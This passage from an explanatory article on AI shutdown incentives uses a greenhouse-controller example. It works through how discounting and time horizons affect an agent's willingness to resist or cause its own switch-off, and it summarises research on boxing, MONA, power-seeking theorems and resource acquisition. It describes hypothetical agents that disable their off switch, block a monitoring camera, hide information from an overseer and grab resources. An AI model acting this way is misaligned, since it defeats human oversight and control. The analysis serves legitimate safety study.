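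The greenhouse has the same problem. If the off state scores −0.1 per step, an agent is indifferent to being switched off only while it expects an average deviation of exactly 0.1 °C. It has a reason to guard the switch in a mild spring, when it expects 0.05 °C, and a reason to get itself switched off in a hard winter, when it expects 0.2 °C. The theorem assumes that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or likes them equally. Thornley is exploring agents that don't meet this condition.

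An agent that seeks shutdown stops working when the greenhouse most needs it, so this mistake is less safe than it may look. The agent may also do damage in order to be switched off. Suppose the agent with a penalty while running can't cut its own power and the staff never plan to do so. It expects a total of −10. If it overheats the greenhouse by 5 °C for one step and the staff respond by pulling the plug, its total rises to −5. Martin and colleagues suggest that a death-seeking agent could serve as a "tripwire" that destroys itself before it becomes dangerously intelligent, but they acknowledge that it would itself be a safety risk.

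## How the time horizon and discounting change the incentive

How an objective scores the off state determines whether a set-point agent gains by resisting shutdown. How much the agent would give up to resist it depends largely on how far ahead it looks. A patient agent that heats a greenhouse might let it freeze for a week to make itself harder to switch off, while a very impatient one with the same set point wouldn't give up even an hour in range.

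### The price of a safer switch

Suppose the agent scores 1 more per step when running than when off, so u_on − u_off = 1. Suppose too that it can cut the switch-off hazard h from 0.01 to 0.001, perhaps by locking the cupboard containing the wall switch.

In the value formula, only one part of the agent's value then depends on h:

1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

This is the expected discounted number of steps the agent runs. At γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, it is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. At h = 0.001, it is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. The difference is about 41, so the agent would accept a one-off loss of up to about 41 points now to get the lower hazard.

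| How the agent counts the future | Steps at h = 0.01 | Steps at h = 0.001 | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| γ = 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 0.74 |
| γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 41 |
| γ = 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 409 |
| γ approaching 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Ten steps, no discounting | 9.56 | 9.96 | 0.39 |

At γ = 0 the agent gives up nothing to prevent a switch-off, because a switch-off affects only later steps and those have no weight. As γ approaches 1, the number of steps approaches 1/h, which is 100 for the higher hazard and 1,000 for the lower one. For the ten-step agent, we add up the chance that it is still running at each step, which gives 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ for the higher hazard and the same sum with 0.999 in place of 0.99 for the lower one.

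The loss an agent would accept to lower the hazard from 0.01 to 0.001 is proportional to the difference between its scores when running and when off. If the greenhouse agent loses 0.1 per hour while running and 10 per hour while off, the difference is 9.9. At γ = 0.99, it would accept a loss of about 403, which is as much deviation as 40 hours at 10 °C below the range. If the agent scores 1 less when running than when off, the table shows the loss it would accept to raise the hazard from 0.001 to 0.01.

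### The effective horizon

People often summarise a discount factor by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, but the agent still gives some weight to later steps. At γ = 0.9 it would give up as much as 0.74 in reward for the lower hazard, nearly twice as much as the agent with a strict ten-step limit, and about 0.53 of that comes from steps after the tenth. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give a formula for how long a finite run must be to approximate an endless one. At γ = 0.99, with rewards of at most 1 per step, it takes 459 steps before the discounted rewards from all later steps add up to less than 1.

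The effective horizon also depends on the length of each step. With hourly steps, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about four days, but with one-minute steps it gives less than two hours.

An agent with a low figure in the table may still resist being switched off, because the table covers only a small hazard at each step. If someone is about to cut the power for good after the current step, the agent with γ = 0.9 stands to lose 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9, and the ten-step agent stands to lose the same amount. If the power cut is 50 steps away, the agent with γ = 0.9 would give up only about 0.05 to prevent it. An impatient agent therefore has little reason to prepare for a planned switch-off, but it may have a strong reason to resist at the last moment with whatever means are available. Whether it succeeds depends on whether resistance needs preparation.

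Dewanto and Gallagher mention that γ can also be interpreted as the chance that the run continues after each step. The remaining chance, 1 − γ, then covers events such as "someone shutting down a robot". This fits the value formula, which multiplies γ by 1 − h. But an agent may be able to lower h, whereas γ is fixed. Dewanto and Gallagher say this interpretation is for terminations that don't depend on the agent's actions and may be inaccurate for others. A designer who uses γ to represent the risk of shutdown therefore assumes that the agent can't tamper with its switch.

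### Average reward as the limiting case

An agent that maximises average reward will accept any temporary loss for a lasting improvement, because nothing temporary changes that average. Suppose the staff restart the greenhouse agent about 100 steps after each switch-off, and the air is in range only while the agent runs. With a hazard of 0.01 per step, the agent runs for an average of 100 steps between switch-offs, so the air is in range half the time. With a hazard of 0.001, the air is in range 91% of the time. This gain is permanent, so the agent would let the tomatoes freeze for ten years to get it.

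If switch-off is permanent, however, cutting the hazard to 0.001 doesn't benefit this agent. Someone will eventually switch it off at either hazard, and its long-run average will then be the score of the off state. It would therefore not sacrifice any score for a lock that only delays switch-off. The agent gains only if it removes the hazard completely or makes it shrink fast enough that it might run forever, and it would accept any finite total loss of score to do so.

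Blackwell optimality avoids this odd indifference by requiring a policy that is best at every γ sufficiently close to 1. A Blackwell-optimal agent would give up any amount of reward below 900 to reduce the hazard to 0.001, and any finite amount to remove it. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that any model with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1 such that, when γ is above it, every optimal policy for a discounting agent is also optimal for average reward. A sufficiently patient discounting agent will therefore behave in the same way. For example, if removing a hazard of 0.01 means giving up 5,000 in reward, the agent will do so once γ is above about 0.9998.

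### Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown

The figures in the table come from one simple model, but Thornley proves a more general result, the Third Theorem. It implies that the more patient an agent is, the more utility it will give up at an earlier step to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button at a later one. Utility here is a number for how well the agent achieves its goals at a given step. Thornley infers that such an agent would also spend time, energy and computing power to influence whether the button is pressed, since it could otherwise have used them to pursue its goals.

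Three conditions carry over from Thornley's other theorems: preferences that don't depend on the other options, transitivity, and the ability to compare any two prospects. The Third Theorem adds two more:

- The agent is indifferent between runs that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- In the case in question, the agent is patient. It would accept a loss at an earlier step for a large enough gain later, and would refuse a gain at the earlier step if the later loss were large enough.

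Thornley's example is again an agent that discovers facts. It would rather discover none at step 1 and 101 at step 2 than 50 at step 1 and none at step 2. It is also indifferent between shutting down after step 1 and running for one more step without discovering anything. By transitivity, it prefers finding none at step 1 and 101 at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1 and then shutting down. So it would give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent shutdown at step 2.

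The general proof compares a run that continues with one that stops. If the agent prefers to continue, patience means it will sacrifice something earlier to continue with a higher utility. If it prefers to stop, it will sacrifice something to stop rather than continue with a lower utility. If it is indifferent, both are true. The theorem therefore applies to a greenhouse agent that seeks to be switched off as well as to one that avoids it.

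Thornley's argument weakens both the hope that tampering will always be too much trouble for the agent and the case for training an agent to dislike tampering, since a patient agent may be willing to tamper despite the dislike. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a way to tamper at a sacrifice it would accept. If the greenhouse agent would give up at most 41, the staff are safe as long as every way of reaching the switch requires it to give up more. Thornley thinks impatient agents are a promising option for this reason, and asks whether people can ensure that tampering always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept.

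However, an agent must also value future rewards to be useful. The greenhouse heater in the earlier example takes 20 minutes to have any effect. With one-minute steps and γ = 0, an agent rewarded for the current temperature would gain nothing by turning the heater on. It would be safe around its off switch, but it would control the temperature worse than a thermostat.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that tests are unlikely to uncover this in sufficiently capable ones. They would therefore forbid developers to build such agents. Developers could still build agents that plan less far ahead, and there are several ways to do so.

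### Heavy discounting

The simplest way to weaken the agent's incentive to resist shutdown is to lower the discount factor γ. This removes most of its reason to prepare against distant or unlikely switch-offs, but it also makes the agent neglect slow disturbances.

Suppose a roof seal is wearing out and, from hour 500 onwards, will leave the air 1 °C below its range. Fixing it now carries a penalty of 1. At γ = 0.99, the discounted future loss is only about 0.66, so the agent leaves the seal alone. It may still fix the seal when the leak is closer, but not if the work needs dry autumn weather and winter has arrived by then.

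The same agent would give up 41 to protect its switch, because somebody might use the switch at the next step, while the leak is weeks away. The designer has to lower γ to about 0.9 to bring that amount below 1. At that setting, the agent would give up only about 0.05 to prevent the leak even when it was 50 hours away, but up to 9 to stop an imminent switch-off. In this greenhouse, discounting makes the agent bad at looking after the greenhouse well before it makes the agent easy to switch off.

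### Fixed episodes and the boxed agent

An agent can instead work in episodes with a fixed end, such as midnight, and count only the rewards before then. The switch matters less to it as the end approaches. To reduce the hazard from 0.01 to 0.001, it would give up to 0.39 units of reward with ten steps left, 0.09 with five, and nothing with one.

A greenhouse needs a new episode every day, though, and the effects of one episode carry over to the next. An agent that counts reward only until midnight has no reason to leave fuel for the morning, and a lock it fitted to get through Monday is still on the door on Tuesday. If the training method adds an estimate of the next episode's reward to the end of each episode, the boundary no longer affects the incentive, and the agent again has a reason to protect its future.

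*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines episodes with a physical barrier. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens. By the time the agent's words can affect the outside world, all the rewards for that episode are fixed. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't raise the reward the agent is trying to maximise.

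This setup leaves the agent with incentives inside the room. Its rewards are never negative, and if the operator presses the button early, it receives 0 for each remaining step. It therefore has a reason to keep the operator from leaving while it can still earn reward. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

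They also worry that the agent might believe its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. To reduce this risk, they make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model needs extra memory if it makes the reward depend on the agent's effects outside the room. Under that assumption, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe.

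BoMAI is a theoretical algorithm that no one could run in practice. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), presents it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. The exception is narrow for our purposes, because a greenhouse controller has to affect the world outside its computer while it earns its reward. The nearest boxed equivalent is an adviser that writes a heating schedule for the coming week. The operator would have to score the schedule before leaving the room, and therefore before anyone could see how the schedule affected the temperature.

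### Plans that look a few steps ahead

Many industrial controllers use a rolling horizon. In model predictive control, the controller plans a fixed length of time ahead, carries out the first action, then makes a new plan from the resulting state. Each new plan covers the same length of time, so the end of the horizon never gets closer.

A rolling ten-step agent would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.39 for the lower hazard, however long it had been running. It would fit a lock immediately if doing so meant a loss of 0.3, but never if it meant a loss of 1, even though the lock would be worth about 32 over 100 steps. The rolling window removes the agent's interest in anything beyond ten steps, but the agent has the same reason as before to resist being switched off within the window.

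van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026), in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, show what a short window can cost in a simulated tomato greenhouse. The indoor climate responds within minutes, but the fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop. A controller that plans one hour ahead sees the cost of heating and none of the benefit of a larger crop. They added guidance from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which estimates what the state of the greenhouse at the end of the hour is worth in the longer run. Across 25 weather records that the policy had not trained on, the guided controller's economic performance was 80% higher than that of a controller with the same one-hour window and no guidance.

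Each simulation covered only a day, and the controller's goal was profit with penalties for leaving the climate limits, so it wasn't purely a set-point agent. The loss would probably be smaller for an agent that only regulated the air, since the air responds much faster than the crop. The guidance also has a drawback for shutdown, because the estimate at the end of the hour takes the long term into account. If that estimate gives a higher value to states in which nobody can switch the agent off, even an agent that plans only one hour ahead has a reason to reach such a state.

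van Laatum and colleagues also describe an older approach, in which a planner first works out a path for the crop over the whole season and a second controller then uses the results in plans a few hours long. This could be easier to oversee, because staff could inspect the season's plan before the controller acted on it.

Rolling windows can also make an agent put things off forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that counts only the current step and the next. It can take a reward of 1/2 now or wait one step for 2/3, so it waits. At the next step it can take 2/3 or wait for 3/4, so it waits again, and it continues this way forever without collecting a reward. A greenhouse agent might likewise put off a roof repair every day because the repair would go slightly better the next day. It might put off disabling its off switch for the same reason,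 but this delay is not a reliable safeguard, because the agent would disable the switch once waiting no longer looked better.

### Withholding credit for long-run effects

An overseer can also look ahead in the agent's place. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training the agent with γ = 0, so that it learns only from its immediate reward and an approval score for each action. The overseer bases this score on how useful the action seems likely to be later, without waiting to see what happens.

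In the greenhouse, the overseer could approve of starting the heater at 7:40 for a delivery at eight, or of filling the fuel tank in October. The agent would learn to do both, although neither improves the temperature immediately. Disabling the off switch would earn the agent nothing through later rewards, and would earn approval only if the overseer thought it was a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using "control incentives". An agent has a control incentive for something if it could do better by controlling it directly. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses an action, it has control incentives for the current and all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has them for the current state, reward and approval, but not for later states and rewards.

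The researchers tested MONA in a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode is supposed to end when the camera detects the first box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then get both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer optimisation horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which it performed well and left the camera alone. The experiment has no off switch, but blocking the camera, like disabling an off switch, takes effort now for more reward later.

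The agent can still do harm within a single step. For instance, it could mislead the overseer about an action, since approval is part of what it maximises. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that a step should be too short for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous in it. If one step of the greenhouse agent covers a week of control, the agent can gain by preventing anyone from switching it off on Wednesday.

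The approval must also not depend on the action's actual consequences. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept them. The researchers based the approval on the decisions that a frozen model made from the summaries. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which improved its score but defeated the purpose of not mentioning nationality. A greenhouse overseer would have the same problem if they simulated each action for a year, included the switch in the simulation, and approved whichever action kept the air in range longest.

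Slow disturbances cause less trouble with this method than under heavy discounting, because the overseer can reward the agent for dealing with them. But the agent has no reason to prepare for a threat the overseer doesn't foresee, and it won't learn good strategies the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that at first looked like a blunder to top players. They did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems, but thought much more capable ones might need it.

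### An agent that disagrees with its later self

The agent that keeps waiting for a better reward is time-inconsistent, meaning it makes plans and then prefers not to follow them when the time comes. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, the agent is time-consistent only with geometric discounting, the usual discounting by powers of γ.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday the agent will have to choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. Suppose the greenhouse agent gets the 16 by running the heater on Tuesday, and the 30 by spending Tuesday installing a hidden battery. On Monday the heater is worth 16/2 = 8 and the battery 30/3 = 10, so the agent plans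 to install the battery. On Tuesday the heater is worth 16 and the battery 30/2 = 15, so the agent runs the heater instead.

An agent that foresees its change of mind has a reason to prevent it, so the change may not be good news for the staff. On Monday it could schedule a program to install the battery without asking again. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that such an agent might also restrict its later self's intelligence, resources or information. Their prediction resembles the usual worry that an agent will protect its goals from people, except that here the agent protects them from its later self.

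The agent could also change how it discounts. If it replaces the weight with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change, it will make the choice on Tuesday that it wanted on Monday. On Tuesday m is 1, so the heater is worth 8 and the battery 10, as they were on Monday. This change also makes the agent more patient over time. At first it gives tomorrow half the weight of today, and after 99 days it gives tomorrow 100/101 of the weight of today.

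An agent that is time-consistent from the start can still become more patient if it weights each reward by its date and not by its delay. Suppose the reward on day t always has a weight of 1/t². On day 10, the remaining weights add up to about 10 times that day's weight, and on day 1,000 to about 1,000 times that day's weight. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes this combination of consistency and a growing effective horizon as an advantage, but it is a disadvantage for staff who test the off switch in the first week and need it in the third year, because by then the agent will have much more reason to stop them from using it.

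Miller and Yampolskiy recommend that programmers choose time-consistent preferences to make AI systems easier to predict. Geometric discounting has that benefit, and its effective horizon stays the same. But it doesn't make the agent any less willing to give up reward for protection at a given γ.

### The discount factor in training and the horizon of the trained system

All of these figures assume that the agent weighs the future by the stated γ. The γ a developer uses in training may have little to do with how far ahead anyone wants the system to look. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that researchers often add a discount factor to keep sums finite, help an algorithm converge or reduce the noise in its estimates.

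The trained system may also act over a different horizon from the one its training objective sets. Farquhar and colleagues note that agents trained myopically can still have policies that work over longer periods, just as language models trained to predict the next token can produce coherent paragraphs. They add that a model might pursue longer schemes because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training, even if MONA gave it no incentive to do so. The horizon can also be shorter than the discount factor implies. For example, a greenhouse agent trained with γ = 0.999 in hour-long simulations has never experienced the consequences of neglecting a roof for a month.

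It therefore makes sense to measure the trained system's horizon directly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a method from behavioural economics in which researchers offer a model pairs of options that differ in reward and delay, then fit a discount function to its choices. According to the paper, one also has to check whether the fitted function stays stable across contexts.

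A model may be imitating people in such a test. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a chatbot chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller amounts sooner. When asked how it knew what it would prefer, the chatbot replied that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate commonly seen in human experiments. That explanation may not be accurate, but it is a reason to test a greenhouse agent with choices about heating and repairs instead of questions about money.

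## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The calculations so far have started from a known objective. Several researchers have tried to show what agents will do when the objective is unknown, by proving that most possible goals favour staying on. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Its lead author, Alexander Turner, also tested agents with an off switch, but this paper is purely mathematical.

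### A world with eight states

Turner and colleagues consider a Markov decision process with finitely many states and unspecified rewards. Their running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter the left room, the right room, or a terminal off state, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance and two further states, L1 and L2 in the left room and R1 and R2 in the right. The agent can stay in L1 forever, but from L2 it has to go straight back to L1. It can stay in either R1 or R2 and move freely between them.

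A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with a visit t steps away counting as γ^t. The policy's value is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state is therefore a full list of what the agent can do from there, whatever the rewards are.

| Current state | What the agent can do | Discounted visits at γ = 0.9 | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
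|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay | Off 10 | 0.50 |
| L1 | Stay | L1 10 | 0.59 |
| | Alternate | L1 5.26, L2 4.74 | |
| R1 | Stay | R1 10 | 0.67 |
| | Alternate | R1 5.26, R2 4.74 | |
| | Move to R2 and stay | R1 1, R2 9 | |

POWER, in the last column, is Turner and colleagues' measure of how useful a state is across many goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [best achievable value from s − reward of s]

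The formula subtracts the reward of s because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

The figures in the table assume that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. From R1, the agent can spend every later step in the better of two states, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. L1's POWER is between these, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because even if L2 is better, the agent has to spend every other step in L1.

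These figures depend on what we assume about the rewards. If we were certain that the agent was rewarded only for being in the off state, that state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that one state usually has more POWER than another without assuming a particular distribution of goals.

### Counting permutations

The proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of each state in the left room and its counterpart in the right room makes going right strictly better, because the agent can do everything in the right room that it could do in the left one. The reverse doesn't always work. If going right is best because the agent is rewarded for staying in R2, the swap moves that reward to L2, where the agent can't stay.

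The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour going right over going left, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left. This definition allows ties.

Suppose the rewards are one 5, one 4 and six zeros. There are 56 ways to assign them to the eight states. At γ = 0.9, going right is best in 25 of them, going left in 20 and switching off in 11. If the rewards are instead a single 1 and seven zeros, there are eight ways to assign them. Going left is best in three, going right in three and switching off in one. In the remaining case the reward is in the starting state, so the choice makes no difference.

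### Keeping options open and avoiding the off state

Turner and colleagues state in Proposition 6.9 that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every γ from 0 to 1. The proposition applies only when every visit distribution available after one action has an exact copy, step for step, among those available after the other, and the agent has no other way into either set of states. They acknowledge that this kind of symmetry requirement is hard to satisfy. An extra corridor in front of one room can break the symmetry, and so can irregular randomness in how the world responds.

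The off state in their own example doesn't meet the condition. The agent reaches it in one step and stays, but has to pass through the entrance to reach either room. Neither room therefore contains an exact copy of "go to the off state and stay there". Thorstad nevertheless presents the result as ranking going left above shutdown at every γ. This ranking can fail if one state has a penalty of 1 and every other state has zero. Switching off then avoids the penalty unless it is on the off state, while going left incurs it if it is on the entrance or L1. Switching off is therefore better than going left in two of the eight arrangements and worse in only one.

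Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown comes from Corollary 6.14, which concerns agents that maximise average reward. The entrances no longer matter to such an agent, since it passes through them only once. A single-state loop is a state in which the agent can stay forever, such as Off, L1, R1 or R2. If the agent can reach at least two of these loops, then for any given one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. The proof again uses a swap: if a reward function makes one loop the only best place to end up, exchanging that loop's reward with another's makes the other loop strictly better, so it is then optimal to end up somewhere other than the first loop.

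This is equally true of R1, so the corollary doesn't single out the off state. The off state is different because the agent can't leave it, whereas it can idle in the middle of a room for a while and then end up somewhere else. So if an average-reward agent's best policy ends anywhere other than the off state, the agent has to avoid that state completely. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. If going left kills the player and other directions lead to thousands of other long-run patterns, most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

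They left to future work whether the same is true of a patient agent that discounts. They did prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at values just below 1. The threshold that Grand-Clément and Petrik proved answers much of the remaining question. An orbit has finitely many members, so some γ below 1 exceeds the threshold for all of them, and above that γ every optimal policy for a discounting agent is also optimal for average reward. Apart from ties, the count in Corollary 6.14 then carries over. That γ may be extremely close to 1, however, and it differs between orbits.

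Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. This is only a conjecture, because none of their theorems includes other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

An optimal policy does not always seek POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are random, the action that leads to less POWER is still optimal two-thirds of the time. The other action keeps more options open, but it is a detour for most goals.

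The count also weights every permutation equally, although designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its actual goal, not on permutations of it.

### Agents that don't maximise

Real agents rarely find the optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore replaced optimality with a weaker property. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and gives a probability for each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ that always reverses a preference for A:

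whenever P(A given θ) > P(B given θ), P(B given φθ) > P(A given φθ)

If such a permutation exists, at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

A stronger version uses n permutations. Each must turn any allowed parameter that favours A into an allowed parameter that favours B, and no two permutations may produce the same result, even from different starting parameters. Every parameter that favours A then has n partners that favour B, none shared with another parameter, so at least n times as many members of the orbit favour B as favour A.

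Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player eats a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that maximises utility lets the ghost kill it in two of the six cases and eats a fruit in the other four.

A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough. Suppose it chooses at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3. In the two cases where death has a utility of 0, it always eats a fruit. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both good enough, so it dies half the time. It is therefore never more likely to die than to survive. Averaged over all six cases, it dies a third of the time, as often as the maximiser.

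The theorem also covers agents that minimise utility, choose better outcomes with higher probability, take the best of several random options, or choose at random from the top fraction of options (quantilisers). More generally, it applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided one set of outcomes contains several copies of the other set. It doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses death for every parameter setting, because such a procedure isn't retargetable.

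The theorem's prediction also depends on what the parameter describes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. If the agent must climb down a ladder to survive and has five actions to choose from, four of them are fatal. When its parameter assigns a reward to each action, the theorem therefore implies that most parameters lead to death. When the parameter instead assigns rewards to what the agent sees much later in the game, most parameters favour climbing down, because the agent can see far more if it survives. So the theorem predicts survival only for procedures that we can retarget from one eventual outcome to another.

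Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable in this sense. Suppose an agent's reward depends on the items it is carrying at the end, and there is a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. An agent that can explore that far will leave the room if the sword is worth more than the key, so swapping the two values changes where it goes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. They speculate that agents will likewise start to resist shutdown once they are able to learn how.

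### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many possible goals, so an agent's goal is not chosen at random from all of them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether the argument still works for the goals that remain. They assume that the agent learns a goal, model that goal as a reward function, and consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When the coin was elsewhere in a later test, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

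Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that none of the states it can reach from there, including the off state, appeared in training. We can therefore swap the rewards of those states and the goal will still fit the training.

Let r_off be the reward of the off state, which the agent receives once, and let r be the reward of some state that it can revisit. V is the expected number of discounted visits to that state if the agent heads there and keeps coming back. Leaving out a factor of γ that appears on both sides, shutting down is worth r_off, and carrying on is worth at least r × V. If shutting down is optimal, then

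r_off ≥ r × V

When V is above 1, r_off must be larger than r, unless both are zero. Exchanging the two rewards makes shutting down worth only r and carrying on worth at least r_off × V, which is more. The exchange therefore turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it.

Whether V is above 1 depends on γ. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, V is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is above 1 once γ exceeds about 0.825. If it needs 100 steps, γ has to exceed about 0.966. Both thresholds are low for an agent that is supposed to plan ahead.

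If n revisitable states meet the condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine such states and 99% for 99. A higher γ lets more states meet the condition, which raises the share.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and all the goals that fit the training are equally likely.
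- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The agent can't reach any state from its training once it is in the new situation.
- γ is high enough for V to exceed 1 for at least one state.
- No reward is negative.
- The reward for the off state counts only once.

The proof would fail without the condition on negative rewards. Suppose the off state has a reward of −1, the other state has a reward of −2, and V is 10. Shutting down is then worth −1 and carrying on is worth −20, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth −2 and carrying on worth −10, so the agent still shuts down. Revisiting a state multiplies its reward, which favors carrying on only if the reward is positive.

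Counting the off state's reward only once also favours staying on. At γ = 0.99, a state that the agent enters at once and never leaves has a V of 100. If that state's reward is 1 and the off state's is 50, the agent stays on, because staying on is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 50. Turner and colleagues instead count a terminal state's reward at every step. Under their convention, the off state would be worth 5,000 and the agent would shut down.

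The assumption about training is also strong, because it excludes any agent that developers have trained to accept shutdown if it later faces the same off state.

### When taking resources is optimal

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) used a model to address the question of resources, which Turner and colleagues later left as a conjecture. Benson-Tilsen and Soares started from a given goal rather than counting goals, and asked under what conditions an agent with that goal would take resources from a place it doesn't care about.

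The model's universe consists of separate regions. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that returns all the resources it uses and some extra, like building solar panels that eventually generate more energy than it took to build them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch. If the extra resources would let it achieve more elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If they wouldn't help it anywhere, the agent neither gains nor loses by taking them, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one optimal strategy still does. If the agent does care about the region, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the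 agent could lose there.

In the toy example, each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a cell to gain one unit of energy and use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every cell, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. It also interferes with a region it does care about, turning the 0s there into 1s or burning them for energy until at most one 0 is left.

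Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that always finds the best strategy and exists outside the universe it acts on. They acknowledge that they can therefore represent self-preservation only crudely, for example by having the agent lose all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states.

### Newer results

Some later work overstates these results. Building on Turner and colleagues, Saklakov (2026) argues in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that an agent without human-aligned goals will seek to avoid shutdown for "almost any reward function". Turner and colleagues' theorem covers most reward functions in each orbit, where "most" allows ties and large minorities, and it applies only in environments that meet its conditions. *The Veto Variable* also distinguishes "most" from "all".

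Saklakov also gives a formula for the largest one-off sacrifice an agent would make to remove human control permanently, assuming that the attempt always succeeds. The formula resembles the earlier calculation of what an agent would give up for a safer switch, and both rely on the assumption that running scores better than being off.

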